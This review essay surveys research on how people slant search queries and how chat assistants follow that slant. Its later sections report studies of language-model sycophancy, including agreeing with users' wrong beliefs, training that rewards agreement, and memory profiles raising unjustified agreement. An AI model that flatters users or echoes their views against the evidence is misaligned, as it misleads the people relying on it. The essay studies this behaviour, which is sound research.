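Researchers can study the wish for good news by first giving people bad news. The experiment in *When freedom of choice leads to bias* involved 763 German-speaking adults with no history of heart disease. They rated their own risk of developing it and took a personality test of achievement motivation. The researchers then told some of them, chosen at random, that their score carried a higher risk of heart disease, and told the rest that it did not. Everyone then saw a mock Google page with 16 results, some suggesting that the participant was at risk and others suggesting the opposite, and chose eight for further reading. At the end, the researchers explained that they had invented the connection between the test score and heart disease.

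Threatened participants chose an average of 4.5 reassuring results out of eight, and unthreatened participants chose 3.8, a difference of about d = 0.53. This can't be compared directly with the 0.36 for congenial information, which is a difference between two kinds of article rather than two groups of people.

Agreement made no clear difference to what people chose. Participants who already thought their risk was high picked about as many results suggesting a risk as everyone else did, even though those results would have confirmed their belief. The researchers conclude that under a threat to health, the wish to feel healthy outweighs the wish to be right. Their test of agreement was weak, though, because they measured prior belief with one question about how participants' risk compared with that of others their age, and because hardly anyone can have had an opinion about achievement motivation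 and heart disease. The researchers suggest using a more disputed topic next time, such as homeopathy or vaccination.

The threat did not change how people rated the quality of the results. In Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, people find fault with unwelcome evidence, as the heavy caffeine drinkers did. In this study, people chose the reassuring results without rating the alarming ones any worse. They saw only titles and short excerpts, which gave them little to criticise.

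*When freedom of choice leads to bias* describes an earlier experiment by Greving and colleagues that isolates the preference for good news more cleanly. The researchers falsely told participants that they had an intolerance to a food additive. Compared with people who received no such diagnosis, these participants chose more links about pleasant effects of the intolerance, such as protection against diabetes, and fewer about unpleasant ones, such as a weaker immune system. Both kinds of link presuppose the intolerance, so someone who doubted the diagnosis would not find one kind more agreeable than the other.

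In the heart disease experiment, skill at finding information did not protect people against the bias. The threat had a stronger effect on people with higher health information literacy, meaning those who scored higher on a test of how well they could find and judge such information. The researchers had not predicted this, so it needs repeating, but they cite an earlier vaccination study in which people with higher health literacy were also more biased in their choices. Skilled searchers may be better at finding the reassurance they want. If so, search training may not be enough unless it also teaches people to look for unwelcome answers.

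People can also protect themselves by not looking, which psychologists call information avoidance. The heart disease experiment could not detect this because everyone had to choose eight results. Outside the laboratory, smokers tend to avoid messages about cancer, and some of the people who declined HIV-prevention programmes may have done so for the same reason. People who avoid information can miss good news too, as when a coffee drinker who never asks about his heart doesn't find out that his coffee is harmless.

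Reassurance can help people cope with a frightening diagnosis, but it can also lead them to underestimate the risk and put off treatment, or stop listening to their doctor. Stronger warnings can make this worse, since people often respond to a frightening message by ignoring it, denying it or playing it down. *When freedom of choice leads to bias* reviews research that found warnings change behaviour more when they also include ways to reduce the risk and leave people confident that they can use them.

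### How to tell them apart

Researchers can separate the three preferences by using some questions where yes is good news and others where yes is bad news, and by putting both kinds of question to people who expect a yes and people who expect a no. The table shows which answer each preference would favour.

| Question | Expected answer | Yes-answer bias | Good news | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
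| Does coffee protect the heart? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does coffee protect the heart? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does coffee damage the heart? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does coffee damage the heart? | No | Yes | No | No |

Suppose the preferences add together, with strengths Y for yes answers, G for good news and A for agreement. From the top row to the bottom, the logarithm of the odds of choosing a yes result is then Y + G + A, Y + G − A, Y − G + A and Y − G − A. The average of the four rows is Y, and the differences between rows give G and A.

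The data from White and Horvitz fill only the top two rows, because all of their questions asked whether a treatment helps. With balanced results, the odds of clicking a "helps" page were 70.4 to 29.6 among believers and 35.4 to 64.6 among doubters. The logarithms of these odds are 0.87 and −0.60. Half their difference gives an A of 0.73, and half their sum gives 0.13 for Y and G together. Agreement therefore multiplied the odds of a click by 2.08, while yes answers and good news together raised them by only 14%. White and Horvitz did not make this calculation, which is rough because it treats every click as independent. But the figure for agreement is close to the 1.92 that Hart and colleagues found across 300 groups. Among undecided people, yes answers and good news raised the odds by 42%, so these preferences may matter most for people who have no opinion yet.

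To use this design, a researcher has to know what people believed before they searched, but asking them may change what they do. Pogacar and colleagues left the question out because participants who had stated a belief could change it only by admitting they were wrong. Public commitment strengthens the congeniality bias, so White and Horvitz may have made their participants more biased by asking. A researcher could avoid this by asking some days earlier, among other questions, or could check for it by asking only half of the participants and seeing whether they click differently from the rest.

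The base rate partly justifies a preference for positive answers, because it gives people some reason to expect a treatment to work. Before White and Horvitz balanced their set, 46% of the Cochrane reviews that matched people's searches found that the treatment helps and 27% found that it does not. But the search results in a study by White and Hassan, cited by Pogacar and colleagues, were far more one-sided. About 81% of the top ten results indicated that the treatment helps and only 7% that it does not.

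People click on whatever is at the top of the page, so an engine that ranks yes answers first will make its users look biased unless the researcher randomises the order. Position within a page also matters. Participants in the study by White and Horvitz changed their ratings after viewing 79% of the pages with the strongest evidence in the top half, and 56% of those with it in the bottom half. An assistant's written answer also presents evidence in some order, so experiments on assistants should vary which side comes first. They should also vary the type of question. Bink and colleagues used treatment questions in their copilot trial, so a click on a favourable result there could reflect any of the three preferences.

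Each preference needs a different remedy. People can favour yes answers without wanting to be proved right, so better search results should correct much of that bias, as they did for the students who saw mostly correct pages. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias in Online Health Search* (Hashavit, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that uses the opinions in medical papers and the papers' measured impact to assess whether a treatment works. The model was less prone to bias than people. An assistant could put such an assessment at the top of its answer.

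Better search results help people less when they are defending a view. *Belief Dynamics in Web Search* found that opposing information rarely changed strongly held beliefs and could be counterproductive. The meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues suggests that giving people a task that requires the other side's arguments is more promising.

Someone hoping for good news may have no view to defend. If the coffee drinker is frightened about his heart, he could respond to more evidence of harm by looking for reassurance elsewhere. He is more likely to keep reading if the answer also includes ways to lower the risk.

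## How beliefs shape the question a user types

A search term or question is directionally narrow if it presumes one side, as "caffeine health benefits" does. Leung and Urminsky ran 21 studies with 9,906 participants on what they call the narrow search effect. In their account, people word a search in line with what they already believe, the search tool returns what they asked for, and they keep the belief because little in the results contradicts it. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

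### From belief to search term

In Study 1a, 768 people rated their beliefs on topics such as the health effects of caffeine and the future price of gas, then wrote a search term they would use to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated the direction of each term from 1 to 7, for example from "more related to health risks" to "more related to health benefits". Any term rated other than 4, the midpoint, counted as narrow. This is a broad definition, because a term rated 5 leans only slightly.

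By that count, 9% of the terms about crime rates were narrow, as were 25% of those about caffeine and 34% of those about the economic effects of the coronavirus. People had a weak tendency to write terms that favored what they believed. The correlation between belief and the direction of the terms ranged from 0.13 to 0.24, so belief accounted for between 2% and 6% of the variation in direction (the square of the correlation).

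The correlation was higher, 0.34, in Study 1b, where 713 people each named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Leung and Urminsky ran this study to show that the effect also appears when people choose their own topic. However, part of the increase may come from differences between the foods people chose. Someone who names soda probably thinks it is unhealthy and asks about its risks, while someone who names green tea probably thinks it is healthy and asks about its benefits. These differences would make the correlation high even if two people who disagreed about soda worded their searches identically.

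Searches outside the laboratory are narrow about as often as searches in it. Leung and Urminsky collected the 73 caffeine terms that people enter into Google at least 1,000 times a month, and 26% of them were narrow. They also looked at Google searches between the 2020 US presidential election and the inauguration. The more Republican a state's vote, the more its residents searched for "Trump win" or "Trump won" rather than "Biden win" or "Biden won" (r = 0.53). This correlation is across states, so it does not show how individual voters searched.

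Few participants said they wanted to confirm a belief. In Study 1b, 8% did, and excluding them lowered the correlation only from 0.34 to 0.31. Self-reports are weak evidence here because, in Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, people do not notice that their search is one-sided. But the result also fits Klayman and Ha's positive test strategy, which people can use without wanting to be right.

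### From search term to belief

To test whether the wording of a search changes what people believe afterwards, Leung and Urminsky assigned search terms at random. In Studies 2a to 2f, each of 1,658 people received one of two opposite terms, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". They searched for it on Google, uploaded a screenshot and rated their opinion. In Study 3, another 774 people read an answer that ChatGPT-3.5 had given to one of these terms. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have started with similar beliefs, so any later gap between them should come from the search results or the answer.

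| Topic | Narrow terms | Correlation of belief and term | Gap after Google results (d) | Gap after ChatGPT-3.5 answer (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 | 0.1 (doubtful) |
| Gas prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Coronavirus and the economy | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 | not tested |
| Bitcoin | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 | not tested |
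| A food or drink of one's choice | not reported | 0.34 | 0.35 (recalculated) | not tested |

On every topic, people's beliefs leaned toward the search term they were assigned. On a seven-point scale of how healthy caffeine is, people who searched for benefits averaged 5.06, people who searched for risks averaged 3.51, and people who searched for both averaged 4.43. People might have taken the wording of the assigned term as a hint about the answer, so Leung and Urminsky showed 251 other people identical results and told them that these came from a search for benefits, for risks or for both. Beliefs did not differ between these three groups, which suggests that the content of the results caused the original gap.

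What people searched for also affected their behaviour. In Study 5, 346 undergraduates in the Netherlands searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then picked an energy drink to take home. Of those who had read about benefits, 52% took the caffeinated version, compared with 36% of those who had read about risks.

A conventional search engine produces this effect partly by matching words. Stafford, in *Confirmation bias in search*, points out that a query for the health benefits of coriander overlaps more with a page that contains the phrase "health benefits" than with one that doesn't. ChatGPT-3.5 does not rank pages this way, and its answers mentioned the opposing view, yet beliefs still moved by about half a standard deviation on three of the four topics. Leung and Urminsky replicated the caffeine effect with a version of Microsoft's Bing that ran on GPT-4.

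These gaps are larger than ordinary searching would produce, because everyone in the experiments received a one-sided term, whereas at least two-thirds of the people who wrote their own term in Study 1a chose one that favored neither side. Participants were also willing to change their minds, since they believed more or less whatever their search results supported. Someone who had already decided about nuclear energy might change their view less.

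### Two effect sizes that do not add up

Two of the effect sizes that Leung and Urminsky report conflict with other numbers in their paper. In Study 2g, 674 people named a food or drink and typed their own search term, but the search engine ignored the term and secretly returned Google's results for either the benefits or the risks of that food. People who saw benefits rated the food 4.30, and those who saw risks rated it 3.62. The paper reports a d of 1.97 for the difference, which would be the largest in the set.

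The test statistic reported beside it, t(672) = 4.51, allows a check. For two groups of roughly equal size:

d ≈ 2t ÷ √df = 2 × 4.51 ÷ √672 = 0.35

The degrees of freedom, df, are the number of participants minus two, one for each group average. The printed figure of 1.97 is probably the standard deviation, because dividing the difference of 0.68 by it also gives 0.35. The same mistake would explain the paper's other figure for this study, a d of 1.93 after leaving out the people who had wanted to confirm a belief. So the effect was real but modest, about a third of a standard deviation. Participants rated the two sets of results as equally useful and relevant, although neither answered the question they had typed.

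The other doubtful figure is the d of 0.1 for caffeine in Study 3. Leung and Urminsky report p-values below 0.001 for all four ChatGPT results, meaning that chance alone would produce gaps that large less than once in a thousand experiments. But they divided 774 people among eight groups, about 97 in each, which gives d a standard error of about √(2 ÷ 97) = 0.14. With that standard error, chance would produce an effect of at least 0.1 about half the time. A p-value below 0.001 would require a d of about 0.48 or more.

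A misplaced decimal point could explain the conflict, since a d of 1.0 would fit the p-value and be close to the 1.08 for Google. This is a guess, and the p-value could be wrong instead. The researchers have posted their data, so anyone can recalculate the figure. Until someone does, the evidence that ChatGPT's answers shifted beliefs in the direction of the question's wording comes from the results on gas prices, crime and nuclear energy.

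### How much of a belief survives because of the wording

Studies 1 to 3 each test one step, and Study 4 combines them. Leung and Urminsky asked 751 people how healthy they thought caffeine was and had them write a Google search term. Some participants then searched with their own term, while the rest had to use "caffeine health benefits and risks". Afterwards, everyone rated caffeine again.

Among people who searched with their own term, each extra point of belief before the search was associated with an extra 0.64 points after it. Replacing their term with a broad one lowered this only to 0.55, which suggests that narrow wording is not the main reason beliefs survive a search.

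The drop may be somewhat larger than those two figures suggest. Leung and Urminsky report a difference of 0.14 between the groups, but 0.64 minus 0.55 is 0.09. The degrees of freedom may explain the discrepancy. They are 366 for one group and 379 for the other, a total of 745, which is six fewer than the 751 participants. Each calculation therefore estimated three quantities, one more than is needed to relate later belief to earlier belief. If the extra quantity was the direction of the search term, then 0.64 leaves out the part of the link that runs through the term, which Leung and Urminsky put at 0.045. Adding it back gives 0.685, which is 0.135 more than 0.55, or roughly the reported 0.14.

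On this reconstruction, the broad term weakened the link by about a fifth. The remaining link is not necessarily bias, because participants rated the same subject twice in one session, with a single page of search results in between, and two people who start far apart should still disagree somewhat after reading the same page. For the man who drinks five cups a day, a better-worded question would probably change his view of coffee only a little.

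### Asking a chatbot instead of a search engine

ChatGPT users in Study 3 read an answer to a question someone else had chosen, so the study couldn't test whether people ask more one-sided questions when they can write to an assistant in ordinary sentences. The main experiment to test this is in *Generative Echo Chamber?* by Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024). They recruited 115 Americans and asked for their views on universal health care, student debt relief or federal funding for sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration authorities. Participants answered on a six-point scale with no neutral option, so everyone had to take a side. They then made at least three queries and wrote a short essay on the topic.

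Forty participants used a search engine that returned a list of articles, 38 used a chat assistant running on the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and 37 used the same assistant with links to its sources. All three systems drew on the same 47 documents for each topic, of which 18 supported the proposal, 20 opposed it and 9 were neutral.

Two researchers who did not know which system a query came from sorted the queries by whether they were consistent with the participant's view, inconsistent with it or neutral. Each participant's score for biased querying was:

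score = (consistent queries − inconsistent queries) ÷ all queries

A supporter of sanctuary city funding who asks about its benefits has made a query consistent with her view. If three of her five queries are consistent and two are inconsistent, she scores 20%. Neutral queries bring the score closer to zero, and someone who asks only neutral questions scores zero, as does someone who asks equally about both sides.

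Search engine users averaged 1.5%, too close to zero to count as a slant. Chat users averaged 15% without source links and 16% with them. Compared with web search, these were moderate to large effects (d = 0.76 and 0.60). The slant was still small in absolute terms. Chat users made about 3.5 queries each, so 15% means roughly one extra query favouring their own view for every two people.

Source links probably made no difference because people hardly used them. Participants in the chat groups opened an average of 0.43 references per session.

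Sharma and colleagues suggest that conversation leads people to express opinions. Their chat users wrote longer and more expressive queries than the search engine users, and one participant began by calling American colleges overpriced and greedy. But a full sentence also gives the coders more evidence of the writer's opinion. "Student loan forgiveness" looks neutral whoever types it, while a question about whether forgiveness is fair may reveal what the writer thinks. Chat may therefore have exposed a slant that the search engine users also had but did not write down. Either way, the assistant can respond to the extra words.

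Search engine users could still choose which articles to open. They clicked on an average of 4.5 that agreed with them and 3.3 that did not. Chat users had no list of articles to choose from, but they spent 117 seconds on answers that agreed with them and 79 on answers that did not.

The scores for biased querying do not show that chat changed anyone's opinion. Attitudes barely moved in any of the three groups, and the essays favoured the writer's own side equally in all of them. The groups did differ in how they judged two new articles at the end, one on each side. On a five-point scale, search engine users agreed with the article supporting their view 0.80 points more than with the opposing one, and the gap was 1.79 and 1.89 points in the chat groups. Sharma and colleagues call this opinion polarisation, but the evidence is indirect, since the same people reported no more extreme opinions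 than before.

### Assistants that take a side

For their second experiment, Sharma and colleagues biased assistants toward one side of an issue by limiting retrieval to documents from that side and the neutral set, and by instructing GPT-4 to favour that side. Of 148 new participants, 73 used an assistant biased toward their own view and 75 used one biased against it. The researchers compared both groups with the 75 people who had used the neutral assistant in the first experiment.

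| Average result | Web search | Neutral chat | Neutral chat with links | Agreeing chat | Disagreeing chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased querying | 1.5% | 15.0% | 16.2% | 42.9% | 12.3% |
| Essay slant towards own view | 35.4% | 34.8% | 34.8% | 51.7% | 15.6% |
| Shift towards own view (6-point scale) | 0.03 | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Extra agreement with congenial article | 0.80 | 1.79 | 1.89 | 2.44 | 1.51 |
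| Extra trust in congenial article | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 1.24 | 0.93 |

People whose assistant agreed with them asked far more one-sided questions. Their existing attitudes also strengthened slightly more than the neutral group's, though the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). An early answer that favours the user's view may therefore encourage the next one-sided question. A sycophantic model, which tends to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, could start this pattern even if nobody designed it to take a side.

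Participants rated the disagreeing assistant as biased against their view, but their bias ratings for the agreeing assistant were not reliably higher than for the neutral one. So users may not be able to tell when an assistant is repeating their own opinion back to them.

An assistant that disagreed with people did not make their questions more balanced than a neutral assistant did. It seemed to make their essays more balanced, perhaps because they had mostly opposing material to write from, but that difference was of borderline statistical significance.

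The difference between the agreeing assistant (43%) and the disagreeing one (12%) is the most secure result, because Sharma and colleagues randomly assigned people to them in the same experiment. They did not assign the neutral group at the same time. The paper also contains two numerical errors. Its introduction gives 213 participants for this experiment, but the groups add up to 223. The paper also mentions 265 newly coded queries, but 148 people with the reported averages would have made about 557. Neither error necessarily affects the averages, but anyone repeating the experiment should publish the full set of queries.

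Nobody appears to have repeated the study by Sharma and colleagues with a newer model. *ConSearcher* (2026), which designs a chat tool for searching online communities, still cites it for the claim that conversational search increases selective exposure. The closest recent test concerns event listings, where people have no opinion to defend. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), people could look for events in music, sports, and arts and theatre. Those who used a chat assistant searched in an average of 1.10 of these categories, compared with 1.87 for those who used filters and 1.62 for those who had both. Chat can therefore narrow a search even when people aren't trying to confirm an opinion, apparently because they ask only for what they already expect to find.

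A newer model should affect a user's first question less than later ones, because the user types the first question before the model has replied. This is an inference, which researchers could test by scoring the first question separately. A slant in the first question would come from the user or the format, while a slant that appears only later would probably come partly from the model's answers.

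### Studies that found little slant

Surveys of Swiss voters suggest that most queries are neutral. For *Google, How Should I Vote?*, Vziatysheva and colleagues questioned 1,100 citizens two months before a March 2024 national vote on two pension proposals. One would add a thirteenth monthly pension payment each year, and the other would raise the retirement age to 66. Respondents wrote three queries they might use for each proposal, which gave 6,427 usable queries.

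Coders classified 89.7% of the survey's queries as neutral. Many consisted only of a proposal's name. Another 3.9% asked about both sides, 3.4% leaned in favour and 3.0% leaned against. Supporters were no more likely than opponents to write favourable queries. However, only 412 queries leaned either way, so the survey had limited power to detect a difference.

A second survey tested whether people become more selective when they choose queries from a list, as they do with autocomplete suggestions. *How beliefs, knowledge, and intuition affect the way we search?* (Vziatysheva, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,070 Swiss citizens about an environmental proposal that went to a vote in February 2025. How people intended to vote did not predict the slant of their queries, whether they wrote the queries or picked them. The one sign of selectivity was that people who doubted that humans cause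 climate change were more likely to pick queries against the proposal.

Slechten and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting the Selective Exposure Perspective to Algorithmically Governed Platforms*, had participants look up social and political claims in a copy of Google whose rankings the researchers controlled. The more strongly participants agreed with a claim, the more likely they were to write a query slanted toward confirming it. They were also more likely to search again when the results did not match their beliefs. The ranking still influenced them, because they used the top results most, and those tended to be neutral.

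Slant can also be too subtle for a coder to notice. Habib, Stoldt and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Amplification of biases on Google Search*, asked 227 American students to write queries in response to imagined social media posts, most of them about abortion. Opponents and supporters of abortion rights wrote queries with much the same meaning and style but used different words. The difference in wording changed which results Google returned, even when the researchers reran the queries on a laboratory computer to remove the influence of search history. Queries from opponents of abortion rights were more likely to return results from right-leaning news sources.

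### What could reconcile the findings

Some subjects have a neutral name. A Swiss voter can search for a ballot proposal by its title, which is the same for supporters and opponents. The question of whether coffee is healthy has no such title, so the searcher has to choose words such as "benefits", "effects" or "risks". Leung and Urminsky expect no narrow search effect where a prominent cue that everyone shares determines the wording. Real political searches fit this expectation. *Google, How Should I Vote?* describes work by Menchen-Trevino and colleagues in which people's actual queries very rarely contained openly partisan language, and such language did not always match their politics when it did appear.

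The same review suggests that people may slant their searches more on divisive topics than on pension rules. Ekström and colleagues had 54 participants choose from a list of queries on subjects such as immigration and abortion, and participants tended to pick ones that matched their political leaning. Blassnig and colleagues found that supporters of Switzerland's COVID-19 law typically searched for its advantages and opponents for its disadvantages, though they had only 65 relevant queries. But topic cannot fully explain the slant, because Leung and Urminsky also found a correlation for caffeine and gas prices, which are less divisive than climate policy.

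Researchers also count different things as slant. The Swiss coders looked for open approval or disapproval, or a request for one side's arguments. *Searching differently?* (van Hoof, Meppelink and colleagues, 2022) instead used a survey of 1,994 people in the Netherlands to study which aspect of an issue a query raises. People with more positive attitudes to immigration more often wrote queries that framed it as a humanitarian matter. Such a query may neither praise nor criticise immigration, so the Swiss method would classify it as neutral, but it could still return different pages.

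Another explanation is that people search for what they expect to be true, which may not be what they want. Leung and Urminsky mostly measured expectations, such as whether gas prices would rise, while the Swiss surveys measured preferences by asking how people would vote. If people use a positive test strategy, their expectations should influence how they word their queries, and the Swiss data provide some support for this. In *No Evidence for Selective Exposure in Search Query Formulations*, the outcome people expected was the main influence on their queries about the environmental proposal, according to notes on a conference talk by Bruns (2025). In the pension survey, people who expected a proposal to fail had 83% higher odds of writing a negative query.

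However, the pension survey does not fully fit this explanation, because people who expected a proposal to fail also wrote more positive queries. Nobody seems to have measured expectation and preference separately for the same question and compared how well each predicts the wording. Coffee would be a good subject for such a test. A man who loves coffee but suspects it harms his heart should search for evidence of harm if expectation shapes his query, and for reassurance if preference does.

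The format of the query may matter just as much. In the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, search engine users' queries on three divisive political topics showed no measurable slant, much like those of the Swiss voters, but chat users' queries on the same topics did. If that result holds, surveys of search terms understate how often people reveal their opinions to an assistant. Slanted questions should be most common when people write in full sentences, have a firm expectation and know of no neutral name for the subject. This is an inference from studies that differ in many other ways.

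### Asking searchers to correct themselves

A reminder might be enough for people who do not mean to search one-sidedly, but the simplest one, asking them to search again, did not help in one study. In Study 6, Leung and Urminsky had 130 people look up caffeine with their own terms and asked half of them to do a second search. The correlation between participants' earlier and final beliefs was higher after two searches (0.73) than after one (0.58). It should have been lower if they had noticed the slant of their first results and broadened the next search.

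That increase could easily be chance. The reported p-value of 0.08 counts only differences in one direction, and the usual two-sided value would be about 0.16. With 65 people in each group, the study was also too small to rule out a slight benefit from a second search. But later queries seem to have less influence. In *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024), 1,321 people made three queries each on debated topics, and most of the change in their attitudes came with the first query.

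Asking people to imagine the opposite search worked better. In Study 7, Leung and Urminsky assigned 431 people to search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. Before rating their beliefs, half of them considered how those beliefs might have differed if they had used the opposite term. The other half considered this only after the rating, so it could not affect their ratings.

Without the early prompt, the two search terms produced beliefs 1.67 points apart (5.16 and 3.49). With it, the gap was about half as large, at 0.87 points (4.76 and 3.89). The prompt made people less likely to be overconfident, but it gave them no information about the other side, so they must have moved towards the middle by discounting what they had read or drawing on what they already knew. These participants also knew that someone else had chosen their search term, and people may be less ready to doubt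 wording they chose themselves.

Boosts, which teach a person a skill for choosing information, also had limited success in changing how people searched when *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025) tested them on participants checking whether an article was accurate. Participants who read the search listings in full did write better queries, probably because they picked up words that the article had not used.

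When the coffee drinker asks about benefits, a copilot could offer a few differently worded questions before it answers, including one about risks, and let him choose. But people can pick the suggestion that suits them, as the Swiss climate sceptics show. Leung and Urminsky had more success when the search engine or chatbot broadened its results automatically.

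## How the assistant's answer follows the slant of the question

An assistant can keep or remove the slant of a question when it rewrites the question as search queries, when it selects from the results, and when it words the answer. Information it has stored about the user can add to the slant.

### Rewriting the question

Leung and Urminsky noticed that Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing sometimes removed the slant from a query by rewriting it. For example, it turned "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons", and "gas prices will go up" into "gas prices prediction". They think the narrow search effect still appeared in Bing for caffeine because it did not do this consistently.

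OpenAI describes how ChatGPT might handle a question about cancer drugs that act on a protein called CCR8. It first searches for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", reads the results, and then looks for conference news about one particular drug. The search query drops the question's conversational wording but keeps its subject. If the coffee drinker writes that he loves coffee and wonders what it does for him, the query may leave out that he loves coffee but still focus on its benefits. Later queries build on the first results, so a one-sided first query could also steer the rest of the search.

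Budaraju (2025) writes in *Introducing AI Mode in the UK* that Google's query fan-out divides a question into subtopics. For "caffeine benefits" these might be alertness, exercise and mood, all of which favour caffeine. Neither company's description includes a step that adds the opposite of what the user asked. Budaraju also reports that early users of AI Mode typed questions two or three times as long as ordinary searches, which leaves more room for an opinion.

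### Summarising the pages

Balanced search results would not be enough to prevent a slanted answer, because the model also reads the question when it writes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) tested this with health questions, supplying the documents directly and wording each question in three ways: presuming the right answer, presuming the wrong one, or neutrally. Every model, on every dataset, was right most often when the question presumed the right answer and least often when it presumed the wrong one. Helpful documents often failed to outweigh a false presumption, though models relied more on the documents when the question was neutral.

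Other researchers also ask one question with opposite presumptions, so that any difference between the answers must come from the wording. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) varies how sure the user sounds, from "I think maybe" to "I'm certain". *FramingQA* (2026) names either the correct option or a wrong one in questions about law, medicine, finance and robotics.

In *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026), models followed the slant strongly when explicitly prompted to support one side, and much more weakly when the prompt only hinted at a side. Most real questions probably fall between the two. A request for the benefits of caffeine is close to an instruction, and an assistant that lists benefits is doing what the user asked.

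People can also slant a question without holding any opinion. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes an experiment by Wynes, Shah and Milardović of the University of Waterloo, who put policy dilemmas to six chatbots. One was whether to stop wind turbines during bird migration, even though this would reduce their emissions savings. The chatbots recommended the same policy about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new. By analogy, the coffee drinker might get a friendlier answer if he asks whether to keep drinking five cups a day than if he asks whether to start. This is a guess, since the researchers found no strong sign of the bias in everyday questions about recipes and home heating.

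### How training can teach a model to agree

Sharma, Liao and Xiao had to instruct their chatbot to agree with people, but ordinary assistants may learn this behavior, called sycophancy, in training. Companies show people two answers to the same message and ask which is better. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the company then adjusts the assistant to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, agreeing raises the assistant's score, whether or not the user is right.

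In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) checked how strongly raters prefer answers that agree with the user. They had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, score how far each answer in three public collections of ratings agreed with the user, then compared the answers people preferred with those they rejected.

| Collection | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap (points) |
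|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters) | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteers comparing chatbots) | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

In the remaining comparisons, the largest group in every collection, both answers agreed with the user equally. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. In the first two collections, the gap was about 14 points for correct factual claims, compared with 10 and 8 points for disputed factual claims, the kind a person might look up. Raters therefore rewarded some agreement that the evidence did not justify, but less than the usual explanation of sycophancy suggests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that rewarding even justified agreement may teach a model to link agreement with reward in general.

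Companies also have language models rate answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose criteria that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and used them to train a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. The model agreed without justification about 3 percentage points more often when training emphasised these values than when it played them down. Values picked at random sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it. Careless criteria can therefore make a model more agreeable, though this experiment shows only a small effect in a small model.

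### How sycophantic recent models are

The best-known figures are already dated. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reviews several from 2025. Wang and colleagues found that when users simply stated a wrong belief, models from seven families agreed with it 64% of the time on average. Fanous and colleagues recorded sycophancy in 58% of cases with medical and mathematical questions, but the more worrying error, giving up a right answer for a wrong one, occurred in only 15% of cases.

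Newer tests show that models differ in how much they follow the user, and that a model can also lean towards its own view. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) tested versions of Grok, GPT, Ministral, Qwen, Claude Sonnet and Muse on questions including 50 about public policy. When a user asked for arguments for one side, every model supplied them, whatever its default position. When the policy questions were hypothetical, GPT, Ministral and Qwen still mostly followed the user's preference, Grok moved towards its own position, and Sonnet and Muse did little of either. When the user wanted advice on a real decision, all the models followed the user less, but their own opinions influenced the answer as much as before.

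An assistant that resists the user's slant may still give an unbalanced answer. If a coffee drinker asks whether to cut down, the reply may reflect a view of coffee that the model acquired in training, and the user can't easily tell.

### What the assistant remembers

Memory gives the assistant a source of slant besides the question. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. It may also use saved memories when it rewrites a query. In OpenAI's example, a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants and ChatGPT searches for vegan ones. Google's version, Personal Intelligence, lets people connect Gmail and Google Photos to AI Mode. It started in January 2026 and later spread to nearly 200 countries, according to PPC Land. Google warns in *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search* that the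 system may connect unrelated topics.

This is useful for restaurants. It could also help the coffee drinker if the assistant remembers his five cups and looks for studies of people who drink that much. But it might instead remember that he loves coffee and make the same studies sound more favorable to it.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect using real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 Mini their everyday questions, an average of about 90 each. The researchers then gave several models personal dilemmas, with and without a memory profile made from each student's chats, and measured how often the advice found no fault with the person asking. They report that the profile raised this rate by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1,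 the newest model tested, showed no significant change.

In a second part of the study, which is closer to search, the students read political explanations by Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini and rated how well each reflected their own views. Using a student's chats made the explanations match those views better, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but only when the model could infer the student's politics. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred them at least somewhat accurately for 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. A user's past chats about recipes and homework may reveal enough to tilt a political answer, though the size of the tilt is uncertain with 38 people.

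The largest effect that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured in finished assistants also came from memory. They tested 14 models with 3,298 messages designed to elicit unjustified agreement. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised such agreement by 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation also raised it, even when it came from a different person, while a long analytical text on another subject slightly lowered it. Part of the effect therefore comes from the presence of a personal conversation, even if it is about someone else.

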